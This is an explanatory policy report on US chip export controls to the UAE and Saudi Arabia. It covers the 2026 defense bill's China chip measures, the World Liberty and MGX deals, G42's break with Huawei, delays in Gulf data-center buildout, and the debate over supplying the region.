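Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for over 50 years, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House passed its fiscal year 2027 version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senator Banks added the AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version that month (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). China objected to the plan to include the three chip measures in the bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

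The Nvidia scandal gave the measures new momentum in November. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on December 3. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the compromise text of more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the President would still have to approve the bill.

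Chris McGuire, who criticized the UAE rule in July, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the compromise bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, to China for 18 months. The Senate bill had set no end date for its ban. McGuire said the compromise would also make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips.

BIS already requires one for large rentals, so the immediate effect in the Gulf may be small. But a requirement in law would stay in place until Congress removed it, even if BIS withdrew or weakened its own rule. The exemption for trusted American companies does not appear in press accounts of the compromise. If negotiators removed it, the bill would add new duties for Gulf data centers without making licenses easier to obtain.

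Trump has not always signed this annual bill. He vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

### The World Liberty Financial and MGX deals

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company founded by members of the Trump and Witkoff families. In early 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, had agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. The parties signed four days before Trump's inauguration and did not announce the deal.

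The second deal involves World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, in this case one dollar. MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, used USD1 to pay for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer keeps the dollars it receives in reserve and can earn interest on them. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

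| Date | World Liberty and MGX | US decisions on the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Tahnoon's company agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | |
| March 2025 | MGX announces its $2 billion investment in Binance | Trump receives Tahnoon at the White House |
| May 1, 2025 | World Liberty reveals that MGX is paying in USD1 | |
| May 15, 2025 | | Trump announces the Abu Dhabi campus |
| November 19, 2025 | | Commerce approves up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 |
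| Early 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the purchase of the 49% stake | |
| July 10, 2026 | | BIS exempts G42 from chip licenses and promises to favor MGX's applications |

Warren called the July rule "corrupt". Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had made $1.4 billion from his cryptocurrency businesses in 2025, including $263 million in connection with the World Liberty sale, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. Earlier that day, she and other Senate Democrats had called for hearings on whether the investments affected decisions on chips and arms sales.

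The White House has denied any conflict of interest and said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Trump said in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his family handled the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff was involved in the sale, and denied that the sale was related to chips.

No public document or testimony shows that the payments changed a chip decision. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* reports that the rule contains no evidence of this. Some facts also fit poorly with a simple exchange of money for chips. G42 waited six months after Trump's visit for its first approval, which covered about a third of the chips it had sought for a year. Commerce approved the same number for Saudi Arabia's Humain on the same day, and Humain has no known stake in World Liberty.

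The UAE's help against Iran may explain why BIS rewarded the country in the July rule, but it does not explain why BIS singled out three companies, all controlled or chaired by Tahnoon. BIS may have chosen them only because they are the UAE's most important AI companies. Records of who proposed the exemption for G42 and the promise to MGX would help establish the reason.

The main criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to officials such as Witkoff but not to the President. The Constitution forbids officeholders to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Courts have not settled whether this ban applies when a foreign official's company buys shares in a President's family business.

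### The parties and the new Congress

Members of both parties want tighter controls on chips for China. Three Republicans and three Democrats first sponsored the Senate's AI Overwatch Act. In November, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, both called for new chip controls, according to Hancock. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey had pressed Trump on his dealings with China in September, when he met President Xi Jinping.

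Democrats and Republicans are more divided over the Gulf than over China. Democrats have led the public criticism of the UAE rule and the World Liberty deals, while Republicans have mostly criticized Nvidia, BIS and diversion through Asia. This helps explain why bipartisan bills restrict sales to China, while none of the five bills would undo G42's approval.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. Just Security predicted in July that scrutiny of the UAE deals would probably intensify if Congress changed hands. Two leading critics of the deals are in line to chair the committees that oversee BIS, Warren at Senate Banking and Gregory Meeks at House Foreign Affairs. In 2026 both could demand that Lutnick explain the UAE rule, but neither could compel him to.

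Committee chairs could subpoena Commerce's records on the July rule. They could also seek World Liberty's business records, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that courts must weigh Congress's need for a President's personal papers. The administration might refuse to hand over internal advice, and a court fight could last until the next presidential election. Congress has almost no practical way to enforce a subpoena against Tahnoon and his aides in Abu Dhabi.

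The new majority could also reject nominees to BIS or, if the deadline allows, pass a resolution against the July rule. It would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required to override a veto of that resolution.

G42's approval expires automatically on April 6, which gives Democrats a better opportunity because Congress would only have to prevent BIS from extending it. They could add a line to a funding bill that forbids BIS to spend money on an extension. If the bill passed, Trump would have to accept the restriction or veto funding for parts of the government. But the bill would have to become law before April 6, and BIS could extend the approval before it does.

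## What US pressure has achieved, and the argument over supplying the Gulf

US pressure has changed what G42 buys. In 2023 and 2024, the company removed Huawei equipment from its data centers and gave up its Chinese investments to keep its access to American chips. The pressure had less effect on who in Abu Dhabi owns Chinese assets, and other Emirati companies kept working with Huawei. Computing capacity in the Gulf is far below what governments and companies announced in 2025, so the argument over supplying the region is mostly about future shipments.

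### G42's break with China

In 2023, G42 was running data centers on Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Biden administration officials pressed it to cut these ties, according to a New York Times report that Fortune (2023) summarized in November. A senior member of Congress then urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. In December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. The same month, Fortune (2023) reported that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware.

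G42 had also reached a secret agreement with the Biden administration. Bloomberg (2024) reported that it was unclear what the company had promised to do with its Chinese assets, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

The best account of what G42 removed is CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by four American researchers who visited the UAE in late 2024. A G42 representative told them the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei equipment and throw it away. The researchers relied on interviews with interested parties, and the UAE embassy helped arrange some of the meetings. Still, Microsoft had just invested in G42 and had reason to check that the equipment was gone.

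The break probably cost G42 less than those figures suggest. One of its representatives admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a lot of its value.

G42 also said it had sold its shares in ByteDance and in two former Huawei businesses, Honor and xFusion. The ByteDance stake was worth around $100 million, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). In February 2024, Xiao said G42 had already divested all its Chinese investments, as Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) reported.

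Five months later, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of G42's China-focused fund. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so the assets apparently moved from one part of his business empire to another. CSIS called this "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

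The transfer reduces one risk, because G42 no longer has a direct financial interest in the Chinese companies that might want to use its chips, but the man who controls G42 still has the same interests.

A more serious allegation concerns G42's conduct before the break. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 provided technology to Huawei, which China's military used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The intelligence is not public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. In November 2025, Commerce approved G42's 35,000 chips, which suggests that officials either doubted the report or thought G42 had changed enough since 2022.

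### How far the break extended

The UAE's separation from China covers AI and little else. A senior Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that a complete break was "anathema" to the country's policymakers. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and their non-oil trade reached $82 billion in 2023. The two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, two months before Washington named the UAE a Major Defense Partner.

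The state-owned telecommunications company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, the same month Xiao said G42 had sold its Chinese investments. The agreement covered energy-efficient networks, including data centers. Eight months later, e& also signed a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

An earlier American attempt to push Huawei out of the UAE's mobile networks had failed. In December 2021, the UAE suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, partly because it objected to Washington's conditions. The UAE had little to gain from giving up Huawei, which could supply good 5G equipment at a competitive price, but it had no comparable substitute for Nvidia in AI. Emirati officials repeatedly told the researchers that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to separate from China. American influence over G42 therefore depends heavily on the United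 States keeping that lead.

The Biden administration thought removing Huawei was enough to justify the Microsoft deal. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" for that reason (Lim 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). But Emirati officials complained that nobody had told them what the country as a whole had to do to earn better treatment. One said this made the government hesitate to go further.

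### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has made a narrower promise. In October 2025, three weeks before Commerce approved chips for Humain, the company's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had guaranteed American officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain was five months old, so it had few systems to replace.

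The promise covers only Humain, not the rest of Saudi Arabia, where Huawei opened a cloud computing region in 2023. Saudi Aramco, which now owns a minority stake in Humain, has also invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu through its venture fund.

There is no public sign of a similar break in Qatar. Its November 2026 chip agreement sets security terms for future data centers, and it is too early to know whether they will change which suppliers Qatari companies use.

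### What has arrived

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will probably miss the target of operating in 2026, or only just meet it. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced on December 8 that it had finished the two buildings and was starting to test their power, cooling and other systems before normal use. The UAE Embassy had promised 500 megawatts in 2026.

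| Project | Plan | Known position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 200 MW in 2026, 1 GW in all | Buildings for 200 MW finished; testing under way |
| G42's chips | 35,000 GB300s approved in November 2025 | A "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026; no later figure |
| Microsoft's three UAE sites | 160 MW, for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100s | Chips equal to about 6,800 H100s by November 2025, and approval for about 19,000 more |
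| Humain in Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 MW from the second quarter of 2026 | Some sites in use; total capacity not public |
| Humain at Oxagon | 1.5 GW | Construction of the first 100 MW began by September |
| Humain's Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Still seeking a builder in October |

CSIS is the source for the Microsoft plan, and the H100 equivalents are Microsoft's own figures converted using TPP. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) gives the targets for Riyadh and Dammam, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describes the Al-Saad plan.

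Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reports that Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in December 2025, but the company did not say how many chips it contained. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain has set up several facilities with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm technology. Without figures for chips or megawatts, it is impossible to say how close Humain is to its first 100 megawatts or to the 3 gigawatts it wants by 2030.

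### Why the projects are late

Licensing caused much of the early delay. G42 waited six months after Trump's visit for its first approval. But licensing does not explain why Stargate UAE was still not running in December 2026. By then G42 had been able to import chips without a license for five months, but the buildings were not ready. Uncertainty about licenses may have made the partners build more slowly in 2025.

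The war has removed much of the UAE's advantage in speed. Before it, connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took an average of about 22 months, versus two years in the United States, according to a model described by Just Security. The model's wartime case lengthens construction by six months, raises building costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds annual insurance equal to 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

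At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year. Companies that receive cheap state money might still build, but private investors would have less reason to. The danger has also continued. The Straits Times reported that Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in an April video. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed.

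**Power and finance** matter more in Saudi Arabia. On November 8, 2026, the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). About $293 million is for GPUs in 25 megawatts of data centers, enough for roughly 8,000 to 12,500 chips. The other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a full gigawatt. Paying for grid connections first makes sense because they take years to build, but the loan covers only a small part of the chips Humain would need to use the full gigawatt.

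Demand may be another limit. Just Security reports signs of weaker interest in the most advanced chips, with many new Gulf deals focused on applying existing AI, such as G42's deal with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools. The UAE's AI minister has said the country does not want to build "blindly" ahead of demand. If that caution lasts, G42 may buy far fewer chips than the July 2026 rule allows.

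### Chinese alternatives

China is a weaker alternative to the US as a supplier of chips than of AI models. In January 2025, CSIS judged that US export controls limited both the quality of Chinese AI chips and the number that China could make. According to press reports that July, Huawei was offering Gulf and Southeast Asian buyers only a few thousand of its older Ascend chips. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would need at least 70,000 Nvidia chips. Chinese production has probably grown since, but China has a large domestic shortage to fill.

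Even so, Huawei has used American delays to its advantage, telling Gulf officials that the slow licensing proved the United States was a selfish and unreliable partner. It was also a leading sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair in October 2024.

Chinese models are much easier to obtain. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American models. A Gulf company can run them on Nvidia chips, so US control of the hardware does not determine which models it uses. G42 had already given up its Chinese servers and its shares in Chinese companies when, in September 2025, it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen.

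Microsoft officials told the CSIS researchers that a large supply of American chips could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because switching cloud systems is expensive. The researchers were skeptical, since a company with enough engineers can work with several systems at once. G42 wants to let its customers use different makers' chips without noticing the difference. That setup would reduce its dependence on Nvidia but not on Washington, because its other suppliers, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also American.

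G42's break with Huawei is evidence against permanent lock-in. The company replaced up to $2 billion of equipment within about a year once it had a better offer. If Chinese chips caught up in the 2030s, it could replace Nvidia's chips too.

### The Gulf's counter-leverage

Gulf money gives American companies a reason to take the region's side in Washington. MGX co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026 and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). AI developers need new capital almost every year, so an investor can have influence just by being able to join the next round. But the investments expose MGX to American pressure, because it cannot easily sell private shares worth billions of dollars or move them out of US jurisdiction.

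A large customer can matter as much as a shareholder. Semafor reported that G42 had given up its stake in Cerebras but remained its biggest customer. Cerebras's ties to G42 also delayed its plans to go public.

The United States also depends on Gulf bases and, less directly, on Gulf energy. It produces more oil than it uses, but a shortage anywhere raises prices for American drivers, and about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. A president who needs Emirati airfields and steady oil prices will hesitate to punish G42 over a questionable customer. The Gulf states also need American interceptors against Iranian missiles. Because the war has made a quarrel more damaging for both sides, each is less likely to carry out a threat over chips.

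American influence also falls once the chips are installed. Georgia Adamson of CSIS told The Cipher Brief that advanced chips are among the US government's strongest bargaining tools and that the government should not give up this advantage too quickly. The April 2027 deadline will therefore put less pressure on G42 if the company has already filled its data centers.

### Three positions on supplying the Gulf

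David Sacks, a White House AI adviser during the 2025 deals, is the best-known supporter of supplying the Gulf freely. In January 2026, he described the UAE and G42 as critical partners, according to G42's press release *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (PR Newswire, 2026). Jensen Huang has made a similar case for selling Nvidia's chips abroad. Their best argument is that the Gulf states will build data centers anyway, and that the United States is better off if those run on American chips and software. The Gulf also has electricity and money that American developers need.

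They reasonably object to strict conditions. A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that compliance had raised the company's costs and was losing it customers. Hussain wants fewer restrictions on the UAE but would still monitor the chips, a position between this one and the next.

Others would supply the Gulf only under strict conditions that American officials can verify. Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that adequate safeguards would be "very difficult but not impossible" and would take a lot of government money and attention. Representative John Moolenaar called for "verifiable guardrails". The CSIS researchers recommended supporting Microsoft's projects in the UAE while being cautious about G42's wider plans, which were 10 to 100 times larger.

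G42's break with China supports this view. The company gave up Huawei when American officials made that a condition of access, and an unconditional offer would have given it little reason to do so. Egan disagrees with those who would keep the chips at home, arguing that the United States cannot deny its technology to the rest of the world and should want to be the world's preferred supplier.

The third position is to keep most large computing capacity in the United States or with close allies. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to this, by limiting how much computing power American companies could place abroad. One argument for this position is Chris McGuire's warning about an American chip shortage. Egan also wants the world's largest data centers to stay in the United States, because developers are most likely to create dangerous new capabilities in them.

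Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule gave away control over computing power for very little in return and encourages companies to build vital infrastructure within range of Iranian missiles. It also expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment. Supporters of this position can answer Sacks that Huawei cannot yet replace US supply. They can answer Egan that the effectiveness of conditions depends on inspections, and BIS has one export control officer in the UAE.

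One G42 executive suggested to the CSIS researchers that American companies get exclusive access to the newest chips for, say, six months before anyone could export them. The compromise would preserve an American lead without shutting the Gulf out, though it would do nothing about Chinese customers.

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts:

| Question | Evidence so far | Which position it supports |
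|---|---|---|
| Could Huawei supply a gigawatt-scale campus? | Not in 2025, and there is no public sign of it since | Strict conditions, or keeping capacity at home |
| Is the United States short of power or of chips? | Egan blamed power and permits in 2025; McGuire pointed to chips in 2026 | Free supply if power is the limit; keeping capacity at home if chips are |
| Can American officials see who uses Gulf data centers? | G42 has promised monitoring, but nobody has shown publicly that it works | Strict conditions if it works; keeping capacity at home if it does not |
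| Is the Gulf a cheaper and faster place to build? | Slightly faster before the war; probably less profitable now | Keeping capacity at home, while the war lasts |

The evidence is strongest against supplying the Gulf without conditions. Washington got its clearest concession by withholding chips, and G42 had nowhere else to buy comparable ones. The choice between the other two positions is harder, because it depends on how well monitoring works, which outsiders have not been able to test.

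### Surveillance and human rights

Some critics would object to the exports even if no chip reached China. Adamson told The Cipher Brief that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are undemocratic countries with a history of surveillance and human rights abuses. AI makes surveillance cheaper, because a model can transcribe calls, recognize faces and search millions of messages for signs of dissent.

The Emirati company DarkMatter took part in hacking and surveillance of journalists, activists and opponents of the government, according to a Wired investigation cited by CSIS. After a public scandal in 2019, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of the company. Xiao had earlier links to DarkMatter, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. He also once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to Democratic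 staff of the Senate Banking Committee. In 2022, an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which had sought information on its critics' accounts.

Egan replied that the United States could not realistically make democracy a condition, because the governments would never agree to it. She preferred to look at where their interests match America's. Supporters of the exports can add that surveillance needs far less computing power than training a leading model, so refusing the newest chips would not prevent it. They can also point out that Chinese companies would sell surveillance systems and ask fewer questions. These are good arguments against expecting chip controls to end repression, but they do not show that American companies should help with it.

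A ban on particular uses would be more practical. Microsoft's 2024 agreement reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires Microsoft's permission before G42 shares the technology with other governments or armed forces. The ban does not appear to cover chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia. Since 2020, BIS's policy has been to consider human rights when it reviews license applications, but suppliers no longer have to apply for a license to ship chips to G42 or to the UAE's government and armed forces.
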